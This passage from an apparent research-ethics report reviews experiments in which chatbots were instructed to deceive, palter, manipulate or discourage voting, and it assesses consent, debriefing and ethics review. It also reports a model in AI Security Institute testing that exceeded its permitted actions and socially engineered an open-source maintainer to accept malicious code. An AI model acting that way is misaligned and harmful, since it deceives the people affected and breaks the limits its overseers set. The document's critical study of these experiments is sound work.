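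The third rating may also overstate how well the correction worked. Participants had just confirmed that they had probably seen false claims, so they could easily guess what answer the researchers hoped for. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of pressure matters little in online experiments. They also point out that their misleading chatbots changed what people believed without much changing what they were willing to post, which would be odd if people were only trying to please. This is a good defence of the second rating but a weaker one of the third, because by then the researchers had told participants that the chatbot had misled them.

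### What happened after the last question

The researchers did not ask participants about their theory again a week or a month later. The planted belief and the correction could fade at different rates. If people forget the rebuttal but remember a striking piece of invented evidence, their belief could climb back above where it started. The two-month result from 2024 suggests that factual corrections by an AI can last, but people in that experiment heard only one side. Here they heard a detailed case for the theory a few minutes before the case against it. A short follow-up survey would have shown whether the correction lasted, and the researchers could have corrected anyone whose belief had risen again.

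The misleading conversations also affected beliefs that nobody had discussed. In the first three experiments, participants answered general questions about conspiracies before and after the conversation, and those who heard the case for their own theory became more inclined to believe others too. This finding was exploratory, and the researchers did not repeat the questions after the correction. The second chatbot was meant to rebut particular false claims about one theory. It may have reduced the wider suspicion as well, but a person could easily accept that aircraft trails are harmless and still think that governments hide a great deal.

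Claim-by-claim correction has another weakness, because a chatbot can mislead people without saying much that is false. In the first three experiments, most of what the misleading chatbots said was true. An automated fact-checker rated only 26.5% of their supporting claims in Study 1 as clearly false, although the figure was above 80% for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in Study 4. Belief still rose by 10.7 points in the quarter of Study 1's misleading conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot can, for example, describe real government cover-ups and let the listener draw the conclusion. A second chatbot that looks for false claims has little to rebut in such a conversation, and the average results don't show whether the correction worked equally well in these cases.

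### People who leave before the correction

A participant who closes the browser after the first conversation keeps the false belief and never sees the correction. Costello and colleagues report that everyone in the misleading condition completed the correction before leaving, which presumably means everyone who finished the study. They also report that dropout after random assignment was about the same in both groups, which keeps the comparison fair but doesn't help participants who left before the correction.

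Suppose that 1,000 people hear the case for their theory and 5% of them leave before the correction. The 5% is an assumption, and the other figures are the averages from Study 1. The 950 who stay end up 5.8 points below where they began, and the 50 who leave end up 13.6 points above it. The average change for the whole group is

(950 × −5.8 + 50 × 13.6) ÷ 1,000 = −4.8 points.

On average, the group still believes its theories less than before, and this would remain true until about 30% of people had left. An average is a poor way to judge whether a debriefing protects participants, because the 50 who left don't benefit from the debriefing of the other 950. If those 50 were typical, three or four of them would have moved at least 40 points towards a conspiracy theory. But people who leave early may not be typical. They may be bored and barely persuaded, or so convinced or upset that they don't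 want to continue.

To reach participants who leave before the correction, researchers can add an exit button to the survey that leads to the written notice, and they can often send a message through the company that recruited the participants. They can also withhold payment until participants finish the debriefing. This is probably effective, but it is hard to reconcile with the Common Rule's requirement that participants be free to stop at any time without penalty. A committee could at least ask how many people the researchers expect to lose between the false claims and the correction, and what those people will receive.

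### Correction as more persuasion

In the correction, as in the original deception, an AI produced a large amount of apparent evidence in a short conversation, and the participant had little chance to check it. Costello and colleagues think their misleading chatbots succeeded because people can't verify facts while they are talking. If so, people can't verify the facts in a correction either. Participants had also just learned that an AI had probably lied to them when the researchers asked them to believe another one.

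A debriefing is supposed to undo what the researchers did, and this one left people believing their theories less than they had at the start. The overshoot is easy to defend in this case. It was about half as large as the drop in belief that the other group had after an ordinary conversation against their theories, and participants had joined a study in which either could happen. The automated fact-checker also classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. For that 2%, however, lowering belief below the starting point would have left people less accurate than before.

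The accuracy of the corrections matters more, because a debriefing is the one part of a study in which participants should be able to rely on everything they hear. When GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories under instructions to be truthful, an AI fact-checker still rated 4.0% of its supporting claims as false. If each correction contained a dozen claims with the same error rate, nearly two in five corrections would include at least one false claim. This is only a rough estimate, since the fact-checker will have made mistakes too.

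In Study 4, people who had heard the case against their theory also received a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low. This is some evidence that the second chatbot didn't simply argue against whatever came before it. Researchers could still make the correction easier to check by showing participants the false claims from their own transcript, each beside a source written by people. They could also explain how the chatbot had made the false claims persuasive. Ross and his colleagues had their best results when they explained the process as well as the facts.

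Researchers face a different problem when they lie about who is speaking. In a 2025 experiment, Esther Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some participants that an AI was a human expert. The AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as it did when it was presented as an AI. The debriefing then has to correct the false belief about the speaker without discrediting the true things the speaker said. A participant who gave up a conspiracy theory because of an expert's explanation might reasonably want to reconsider after learning that there was no expert.

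### Four other studies

Researchers at MIT had already tested deliberately deceptive AI with a much simpler debriefing. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3, which is now a very old model. The researchers asked 1,192 people to judge whether 20 news headlines or trivia statements were true, then showed them AI feedback, about half of it deceptive, and let them change their answers. Deceptive feedback with an explanation was more convincing than honest feedback with one.

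MIT judged the study exempt as a benign behavioural intervention. The consent text that Danry and colleagues quote describes questions about "attitudes towards information and AI systems" and doesn't mention deception, so it is hard to see how participants agreed to be deceived. It also requires anyone under 18 to get their parents' consent, although the exemption covers only adults.

Afterwards, participants read that "some of the feedback from the AI system was simply deceptive", but were not told which feedback. Correcting their beliefs would have been much easier than in the conspiracy experiments, because the researchers had selected every explanation in advance and could have given each person a list of the right answers. They would have needed to check that list, because one of their printed examples is wrong. It treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and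 labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but black boxes are bright orange. If the study used the same labels, some participants who rejected a "deceptive" explanation were rejecting the truth.

Other researchers have planted opinions about everyday decisions. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for advice on subjects such as loneliness, careers or investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, either beneficial or harmful, such as making the person more dependent on it. An ethics committee approved the study. The researchers avoided extreme topics and revealed the hidden incentive at the end. They treated the study as authorised deception, which requires telling participants beforehand that the study will mislead them. They report that participants were informed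 of the procedures and consented, but they don't describe giving this warning.

These opinions are harder to correct than a conspiracy theory, because many of them concern questions with no right answer. If a chatbot has persuaded someone that high-risk investments are generally a good idea, the researchers can reveal why it said so, but they can't restore the person's earlier judgement by pointing to a fact. A team led by Sahand Sabour ran a similar test in Hong Kong with manipulative AI advisers. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, advisers with hidden objectives moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices, and giving the AI explicit psychological tactics added little to the effect.

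Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, adapted the harmful version of Shen's adviser to test a protective interface called DISARM. The interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation to about half of the 488 participants. People without it moved 15.3 points towards the adviser's hidden objective on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with it.

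*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which the deception concerned a purchase. The researchers told 2,012 regular readers of eBooks to choose a book that they would receive after the study, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted them.

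| Study | Review | What participants learned beforehand | What they learned afterwards | What researchers measured after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Exempt | The study concerned attitudes to information and AI | Some feedback was deceptive | Nothing |
| Costello and colleagues | Exempt | Information might not be accurate | The AI had probably made false claims, which a second AI rebutted | Belief in the chosen theory |
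| Shen and colleagues | Committee approval | The study's procedures | The AI's hidden incentive and the purpose of the research | Nothing |
| Salvi and colleagues | Committee approval | They had agreed on the recruitment site to join studies with deception; one group also learned that the chatbot would promote some books | The purpose of the study and which books were sponsored | Whether people kept their book |
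| Smith and colleagues | Not described | Not described | The AI's manipulative instructions and hidden objective | Ratings of the advice and trust in AI |

Salvi and colleagues recruited through Prolific and invited only members who had told the platform they were willing to join studies involving deception. This method gets people's agreement without revealing that a particular study is deceptive, but they agree only once to deception in general, perhaps months earlier, and learn nothing about the study's subject or risks. The researchers also told the chatbot that participants had "fully consented to being deceived", which was at least broadly true. The Zurich team had put a similar but false claim into a prompt for its Reddit experiment.

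The same study provides evidence on how much a franker consent form would change an experiment's results. One group knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly lower than the 61.2% in the group without a warning. The researchers tested the two groups a few weeks apart, and the data are compatible with a reduction of as much as 15 points, but the chatbot remained highly persuasive despite the warning. Researchers who leave out a warning because they expect it to ruin their experiment should have to give the ethics committee evidence for that expectation.

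### How choices and ratings moved after debriefing

Salvi and colleagues measured the effect of debriefing by giving participants a real choice, before and after the debriefing, between keeping their book and exchanging it for $1. Among people who had used the search page, the share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. It fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had merely listed sponsored books first, and by about 5 points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had actively promoted them.

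Only about 38% of people in those groups had kept their book to begin with, so a change of five points means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The five points also include people who had chosen a book that wasn't sponsored and had no particular reason to give it up, so the effect on people the chatbot had steered was probably larger.

It is hard to say how much of this reaction was correction. The group that had seen warnings and labels throughout reacted just as strongly as the others, even though the debriefing told them less that was new. Some people may have given up a book they liked out of annoyance, and others may have kept a book they would never have picked on their own because the only alternative was a dollar. The debriefing would have undone the steering better if it had let people choose again.

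The researchers also misled participants by accident. After collecting the data, they found that they couldn't send out the books, so they paid people the price of the book instead. Books in the catalogue cost at least $2.99, and $7.40 on average. Anyone who took the dollar in response to the debriefing therefore received less money than if they had ignored the debriefing.

Smith and colleagues asked people to rate the adviser's advice on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after they learned about the adviser's hidden objective.

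| Rating of the advice | No warnings: before | No warnings: after | Warnings: before | Warnings: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| "I plan to act on at least some of this advice" | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Learning the truth changed every rating in the expected direction, but people who heard about the manipulation only afterwards were still more inclined to follow the advice (3.63) than people with warnings had been before the debriefing (3.23). Since the researchers assigned the warnings at random, this is fairly good evidence that a debriefing doesn't fully reverse the effect of manipulating people without warning them. Some of the remaining intention to follow the advice may be harmless, because even a manipulative adviser says some sensible things. The researchers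 did not ask people to rate the belief itself again, so the study can't show how much of the 15.3-point shift remained.

Debriefing also lowered people's trust in AI in general. Among participants without warnings, agreement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 at the start of the study to 4.52 after the debriefing. Willingness to act on an assistant's advice without checking it fell from 3.29 to 2.99. A committee could see this loss of trust as a harm, or as an accurate lesson from dealing with a dishonest assistant.

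In the conspiracy experiments, trust in AI had instead risen by the end of the misleading conversation. In Study 1, it rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot had argued for their theory, and by 0.37 points among people whose chatbot had argued against it. People also found the misleading chatbot more informative and less adversarial. If participants had left at that point, they would have trusted AI more because a chatbot had lied to them convincingly. The results from Smith and colleagues suggest that the correction would have reduced that trust, but the second chatbot might have restored some of it by being helpful. Costello and colleagues could have found out by asking the trust question again at the end.

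## Manipulation tests run by Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

University committees reviewed most of the experiments that planted false beliefs. But companies that build AI models and government bodies concerned with their risks do much of the testing of AI persuasion, and they can review their own studies, as Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute do. Without internal review, such studies sometimes get no review at all. A notorious example is the experiment on its users' emotions that Facebook published in 2014.

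### Facebook's emotional-contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words themselves and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The differences were at most about one word in a thousand.

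Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. Nobody had asked the users for permission, but the three argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. The Munich team later made a similar argument about X's terms of service. The argument was especially weak in Facebook's case because the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment.

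Cornell's ethics board decided it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock saw only results, never data on identifiable people. Stony Brook's ethics office later reasoned the same way about Koko's test on people at risk of self-harm. Both decisions fit the Common Rule's wording. But the Facebook article lists all three authors as having designed the research. No ethics committee reviewed the change to users' feeds, which was the part of the study that could affect them.

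In July 2014 the journal published an "expression of concern", a formal warning short of retraction. Its editor-in-chief accepted that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Defenders of the study included the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who pointed out that Facebook filters everybody's feed anyway and argued that a company that tests the effects of its choices behaves better than one that never checks. This is a good argument for running experiments, but it doesn't explain why the company alone should decide which ones are acceptable. Facebook announced stricter internal review that October. In 2016, two of its employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the process, in which managers looked at proposals first and could pass sensitive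 ones to a group drawn from several parts of the company.

### DeepMind's nine studies

DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro were much more intrusive than Facebook's experiment, but the participants had signed up for research. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India recruited through crowd-working sites. The studies extend the testing DeepMind reported in the documents released with Gemini 3 Pro.

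Each participant rated a policy, investment or food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

- In one condition, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. These included appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perceptions.
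- In another, Gemini had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- In the control condition, people turned over cards with written arguments and did not talk to an AI.

The cards also favoured one side, so all 10,101 people received slanted information. The study therefore compares Gemini with biased cards rather than neutral information.

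The researchers then tested whether people would act on their opinions, using cover stories and small bonuses.

| Subject | Cover story | First request | Request involving money | What the researchers had invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Local non-profits were partners in the study | Sign a petition | Donate some of a bonus ($3 in the US) | The non-profits |
| Finance | Participants were trying out an AI investment platform | Talk to a financial adviser | Stake some of a bonus ($1 in the US) on the chosen strategy | The funds and the market simulation |
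| Health | Participants were trying out an AI health platform | Talk to a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial of a supplement | The supplements |

Participants believed they were risking money that was theirs to keep. The donations and investments never took place, so the researchers presumably paid everyone in full. In the policy studies, the researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window, so participants couldn't look up the non-profits and find that none of them existed.

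At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to confirm that they had understood it. This debriefing was more demanding than most in university studies of AI persuasion. Volunteers in the California phishing study saw an explanation only if they clicked a link. But the quiz tested only whether participants understood that the researchers had misled them. The researchers didn't measure opinions again after the debriefing, so they don't know whether those opinions returned to where they started.

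This may not matter much for the funds and supplements. Somebody who learns that a supplement is fictitious no longer needs an opinion about it, although they might keep the general idea that a stronger remedy is worth the side effects. But the policies were real. One was a plan to replace India's existing farm subsidies, and people who changed their minds about it left the study with the new opinion.

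### The limit on harm

Akbulut and colleagues write that it is "not defensible to induce real harm" in experiments on people, and cite the Belmont Report. They therefore measured small, ostensible harms as signs of larger ones. But their definition of manipulation also distinguishes between harm in the outcome, such as a bad investment, and harm in the process, which they say occurs whenever someone tries to subvert another person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. The experiment did harm people by that definition, because the researchers told Gemini to manipulate about a third of the participants. They must mean that it caused no serious or lasting harm, which is a reasonable standard but less strict than the one they state.

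The limit also affects what the studies can measure. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't observe such harm directly in an ethical experiment, so someone has to extrapolate from how manipulation affects a dollar bonus to how it would affect a person's savings.

It is unclear whether extrapolating from these studies overstates or understates the danger. It may overstate it, since people may be easier to persuade about a fund they have never heard of and can't look up, and may be careless with a dollar. But the researchers did not try highly personalised techniques on vulnerable people or study companionship, romance or mental health, where manipulation might work best. They suggest these subjects for future work, but an ethics committee would have good reasons to refuse many such studies,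 so the most worrying uses of persuasive AI may remain the least measured.

The results could help a committee decide which conditions a future study needs. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A researcher repeating the policy study would struggle to justify telling the model to frighten people or make them doubt their perceptions. Instructions to manipulate are easier to justify in finance and health, where the version that received them did better on some measures.

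### What is public about DeepMind's committee

Akbulut and colleagues say the nine studies ran under the supervision of DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC), which they describe as an internal review board chaired by independent academics. They don't name the chairs, describe the other members, or say whether the committee can stop a study or what it asked them to change. By comparison, Zurich's faculty committee, which failed to stop the Reddit experiment, has public rules of procedure.

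Independent chairs are a real safeguard because they have careers elsewhere and can risk displeasing the company. How much they can do depends on who else votes and whether the company can overrule them. McKee, who works at DeepMind, argues that reviewers should have no stake, financial or otherwise, in a study's results. Employees who own shares in Google's parent company would have a financial stake, even if small, in a test that could delay a Gemini model. It is unclear how HuBREC relates to the review committee DeepMind set up in 2019.

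HuBREC does decide on individual applications. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) reports a numbered "favorable opinion" for a pilot study in which 30 DeepMind volunteers tried a way of adjusting a chatbot's content filter. The researchers recruited the volunteers through internal messaging groups. McKee warns that inviting a company's own employees can put pressure on them, especially if the researchers work there too. This was probably a minor concern in a study with volunteers and a content filter, but an outside reviewer could raise it more comfortably than a colleague could.

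In a later DeepMind study, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They report approval by "an internal ethics board", which may or may not be HuBREC.

The advice study's safeguards are easier to judge than its reviewer is. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the researchers noticed the chatbot making conversations more emotional and changed its instructions before the main study. They debriefed everyone, including people who had dropped out partway, and let participants have their data permanently deleted. The researchers who ran the conspiracy-theory experiments did not report reaching people who dropped out.

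### The AI Security Institute's studies

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. Its Human Influence team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in two years, according to *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AI Security Institute, 2026). Most of these participants seem to come from one project, in which the institute tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues in three experiments with over 76,000 people. A year earlier, the summary of a talk by a staff member, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), gave a total of nearly 100,000. The higher figure may include studies by partners or count some people twice.

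Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the Institute and the University of Oxford, led the project and published it in *Science* in 2025. The team trained and prompted models to be more persuasive, and found that the methods that worked also tended to make the models less accurate. The project therefore exposed people to false claims, although it did not aim to plant false beliefs.

Hackenburg's team then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The first results appeared in June 2026, and the team later added a follow-up survey. The first three of the four experiments were about British policies. The persuaders were ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters, professional fundraisers and several leading AI models.

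The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They also didn't ask them to guess, because most people took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations. Participants usually had strong clues, since the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The team also ran a version that limited the AI to human length and speed, to test whether its advantage came from the amount it wrote. The advantage over the debaters disappeared, and participants rated this AI as more human-like. Because the limits also made the AI harder to recognize, a reviewer should have looked at that version separately.

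The omission would have become a lie if a chatbot had claimed to be human when asked, so reviewers needed to read the chatbots' instructions as well as the consent form.

False claims were the larger risk. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and their accuracy varied widely between models. People were almost completely unable to tell when claims were inaccurate, and the share of false claims barely correlated with their sense that the persuader had lied. Telling participants to be sceptical would therefore have given them little protection. The researchers had checked many of the conversations with fact-checking software, so they could have sent people a list of likely errors. Their article does not mention a debriefing, though it leaves much of the procedure to a supplement.

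The follow-up survey can help ethics committees judge whether persuasion has lasting effects. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9.

It also matters that a government body paid for the British experiments. On each policy, every persuader argued for the same assigned position, chosen from those the debaters expected to argue best. The eight-week American trial instead gave participants arguments against their own views, so it pushed people in both directions. With about 4,000 participants, the British experiments couldn't have affected national politics. Still, when a state funds research that moves citizens towards particular policies, a committee has good reason to ask who chose the positions and whether they favour one party.

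### Real money for a real charity

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to the AI gave 21p more on average, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7p more.

The cost to participants was small. The 1,528 people in the AI group donated about £325 extra in total (1,528 × £0.213), which is less than three hours' pay for one of the fundraisers. Four and a half months later, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

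This design is in one way more honest than DeepMind's. People who thought they were giving to charity really were, so the researchers had no invented charity to disclose. It also measures a real decision. But a real donation is harder to reverse, and a participant who learned afterwards that the moving appeal came from a machine might have wanted the money back. The researchers could have offered a refund and let the charity keep its donation at very little cost.

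### Two approvals

The Oxford Internet Institute's departmental ethics committee and the AI Security Institute's Research Assurance Board both approved the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues give a reference number for Oxford's decision. They don't explain who sits on the Board, what standards it applies, or whether it mainly considers participants' welfare or the AI Security Institute's own legal and security risks.

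Double review gave participants more protection than the Board could have given alone, because Oxford does not answer to the government for its decisions. The Oxford committee was not completely independent of the researchers, since it belongs to the department where Hackenburg and another of them work. The second review also depended on Oxford's involvement, so if the Institute ran a similar study using only its own staff, the Board might be the only reviewer.

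Outsiders can check little of what the persuaders told people. The team released 24 of its 18,978 conversations as examples, along with measurements taken from the rest. The Institute doesn't allow its researchers to share transcripts with third parties, because many contain personal data and someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model. These are good reasons, but in the Zurich case, Reddit let the moderators release the bots' comments, which allowed independent researchers to discover how often the bots had invented identities. Nobody could do the same here without the Institute's permission, so the reviewers' access to the transcripts is more important.

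### What other AI companies disclose

McKee recommends that researchers report which body reviewed a study, what it decided and the reference number. Most of the studies by the developers and the Institute omit at least one of these details.

| Study | Reviewer | Reported outcome | Reference number |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, content filter (*Recourse for reclamation*) | HuBREC | Favourable opinion | Yes |
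| DeepMind, manipulation (Akbulut and colleagues) | HuBREC | "Supervision" | No |
| DeepMind, relationship advice (Akbulut and colleagues) | "An internal ethics board" | Approved | No |
| AI Security Institute and Oxford (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Oxford committee and Research Assurance Board | Approved by both | For Oxford only |
| Anthropic, written arguments (2024) | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
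| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2024) | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |

In April 2024 Anthropic published a test in which 3,832 people rated their agreement before and after reading arguments by its Claude models or by humans. One of the instructions allowed the model to make up facts and sources, and the resulting arguments were among the most persuasive. Anthropic's post does not appear to name an ethics committee or explain how the company corrected the invented facts.

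OpenAI tested the voice version of GPT-4o on more than 3,800 Americans and reported the results in the model's safety documentation in August 2024. It measured party preferences and recruited only in states without close Senate races, which protected the public as well as the participants. After a follow-up survey a week later, it debriefed participants with audio clips supporting the opposite view. OpenAI had evidently considered the ethics, but its account doesn't identify a reviewer. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab described a four-week trial of how ChatGPT affects people's wellbeing and reported that an ethics board had approved it. Companies seem to disclose more about ethics review when they work with a university.

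Meta, Facebook's parent company, does not appear to have published a comparable persuasion test of its Llama models. The best public description of its internal review dates from 2016, before chatbots could hold a persuasive conversation.

These gaps don't prove that nobody reviewed the studies, since AI papers often don't mention ethics review. Companies may regard a safety test as product testing, where nobody expects them to name a review committee. But when a company doesn't mention review, readers can't tell whether it reviews its tests carefully or never reviews them.

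### Companies as their own reviewers

In-house reviewers have several advantages. They can test a model before its release, when a university committee would need a confidentiality agreement to learn that it exists. They can ask the engineers how the model behaves under pressure and read earlier conversations with it. They can also probably decide in time for the results to affect a launch, although DeepMind and the Institute haven't published how long their reviews take.

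McKee points out that a company testing an unreleased model may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if an agreement allows people to report harm, its legal language may scare them out of doing so or make them fear losing their pay. An in-house committee that wanted the form changed would have to ask its own employer's lawyers to rewrite it.

A developer's conflict of interest can give it a reason to favour strict ethics review as well as lenient review. It wants its safety tests to go ahead, but it also benefits if they find little danger. If an ethics committee forbids vulnerable participants, large sums and long exposure, participants are safer, but the model is also likely to look safer. DeepMind's limits on harm seem justified, and a university would probably have imposed similar ones. But when the reviewers work for the company that sells the model, outsiders have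 to trust that the limits are there to protect participants.

A government institute has less reason to make a model look harmless, because its job is to find dangers. But it may be tempted to run larger and more alarming experiments than it needs, which is also a conflict of interest. Outside reviewers like Oxford's are better placed to resist that temptation.

Some secrecy is necessary in both cases, because a prompt that makes a model manipulative is also useful to a manipulator, but that doesn't justify hiding the reviewers. DeepMind and the Institute could publish who sits on their committees, what powers those committees have and how many studies they have rejected or changed, without revealing anything about a model.

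Even a well-run ethics committee reviews only the studies that researchers submit to it. The Institute reports that in summer 2026, during its own testing, a model solving a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Unlike in the case of the flawed Linux patches, nobody had planned an experiment on a person, so there was no consent form or debriefing to review. The maintainer was still owed an explanation, as much as any volunteer in a manipulation study.

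## Studies designed in one country and run on people in another

Oxford and the AI Security Institute, both in Britain, reviewed experiments about British policies. Researchers can just as easily run a chatbot experiment abroad, because they need only a website and a company that recruits participants. In 2024 and 2025, a team based mainly at American universities had chatbots argue for candidates in conversations with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Google DeepMind tested manipulation on 2,762 people in India. There is no public sign that a committee in Canada, Poland or India reviewed any of this work.

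### Chatbots that argued for candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants first rated the candidates against each other on a 0–100 scale, said how likely they were to vote, and wrote about the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. The chatbot usually received these answers. It then exchanged three rounds of messages with the participant.

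| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Date of the vote | 5 November 2024 | 28 April 2025 | 18 May 2025, with a runoff on 1 June |
| Extra support for the more left-wing candidate | Harris, 3.1 points | Carney, 8.4 points | Trzaskowski, 9.5 points |
| Extra support for the more right-wing candidate | Trump, 2.2 points | Poilievre, 9.8 points | Nawrocki, 6.3 points |

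The last two rows compare people whose chatbot supported the candidate with people whose chatbot supported the opponent. The figures are percentage-point differences in how people said they would vote if the election were held that day, and nobody checked how they actually voted.

The American effects are small but not trivial. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. About a third of the chatbots' effect on candidate preference remained when the team recontacted the American participants an average of 41 days later. The team suspects that the effect was larger in Canada and Poland partly because Americans had already heard so much about Trump.

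The team ran another experiment with 501 people in Massachusetts in the week before the 2024 election. Chatbots argued for or against a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, while a control group heard arguments that cats are better than dogs. Some effects on support for the measure exceeded ten points on a 100-point scale.

The researchers told the election chatbots to stick to facts, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. Random assignment gave each side about the same number of chatbots but could not ensure that participants received equally accurate information.

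### Telling Americans not to vote

Besides trying to win support for their candidate, the American chatbots tried to influence whether participants voted. If a participant already favoured the chatbot's candidate, the chatbot encouraged them to vote. If the participant favoured the opponent, the researchers told the chatbot to make them less likely to vote and suggested arguments, such as that a single vote would not change the result or that abstaining could be a principled protest.

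This instruction is more troubling than the one to argue for a candidate, because someone who stays at home loses their say in the election rather than just changing their mind about Harris or Trump. The instruction doesn't appear to have worked. Participants' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.4 to 2.6 points when the chatbot agreed with them and did not change significantly when it opposed them. But neither the researchers nor the people who reviewed the study could have known that in August 2024.

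The team dropped the instruction, the most objectionable part of the design, in Canada and Poland, apparently for practical reasons. It explained in its replies to the journal's referees, published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), that urging people to switch candidates while also urging them to stay at home may have sent a mixed message and weakened the effect.

### What participants knew, and when

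In their instructions, the researchers told participants that they would talk to a "neutral and non-judgemental" AI and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. The AI was not neutral, but a press summary by Nature Asia (2025) describes participants as aware that it would try to persuade them. The consent form may have contained a warning that the later instructions contradicted, or the summary may be wrong. The instructions are better evidence of what participants believed during the conversation, because participants read them just before it began.

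In the American study's debriefing, participants learned that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade them and change their interest in voting, and that they should not treat its messages as impartial advice. The researchers reminded them that voting is a crucial right and pointed them to official election websites and non-partisan fact-checkers. Participants had to find the specific errors themselves, as in most of the experiments that misled people.

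The team told the referees that it debriefed people before the election to avoid affecting real votes. It is unclear whether American participants were debriefed at the end of the first conversation, in August or September, or only in the follow-up survey, which ran from 4 October to 2 November. If the debriefing came only in the survey, the 370 people who did not return for it may have missed the debriefing, and some of the others had probably already voted early. If it came straight after the conversation, a third of the effect remained despite the debriefing.

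There was much less time in Canada. The team chose its new countries after receiving the referees' first reports, one of which is dated 17 April 2025. The Canadian conversations therefore most likely happened in the last eleven days of the campaign. Advance voting began on 18 April, so a debriefing had to come at the end of the conversation to be of much use.

### Which committees reviewed the election studies

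MIT's committee judged the American experiment exempt. That decision seems hard to justify given the false assurance of neutrality, unless participants had agreed beforehand to be misled. The exemption category also requires an intervention to be benign, and the attempt to reduce turnout does not clearly meet that requirement.

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* does not name an ethics committee for Canada or Poland. In both countries, the team told some of the chatbots that they were part of a research study "with ethical approval". The team may well have obtained approval, perhaps again from MIT, but this instruction is weak evidence of it because it was written to make the models cooperate, and it doesn't identify who gave the approval. The Zurich team told its models that Reddit users had consented when they had not.

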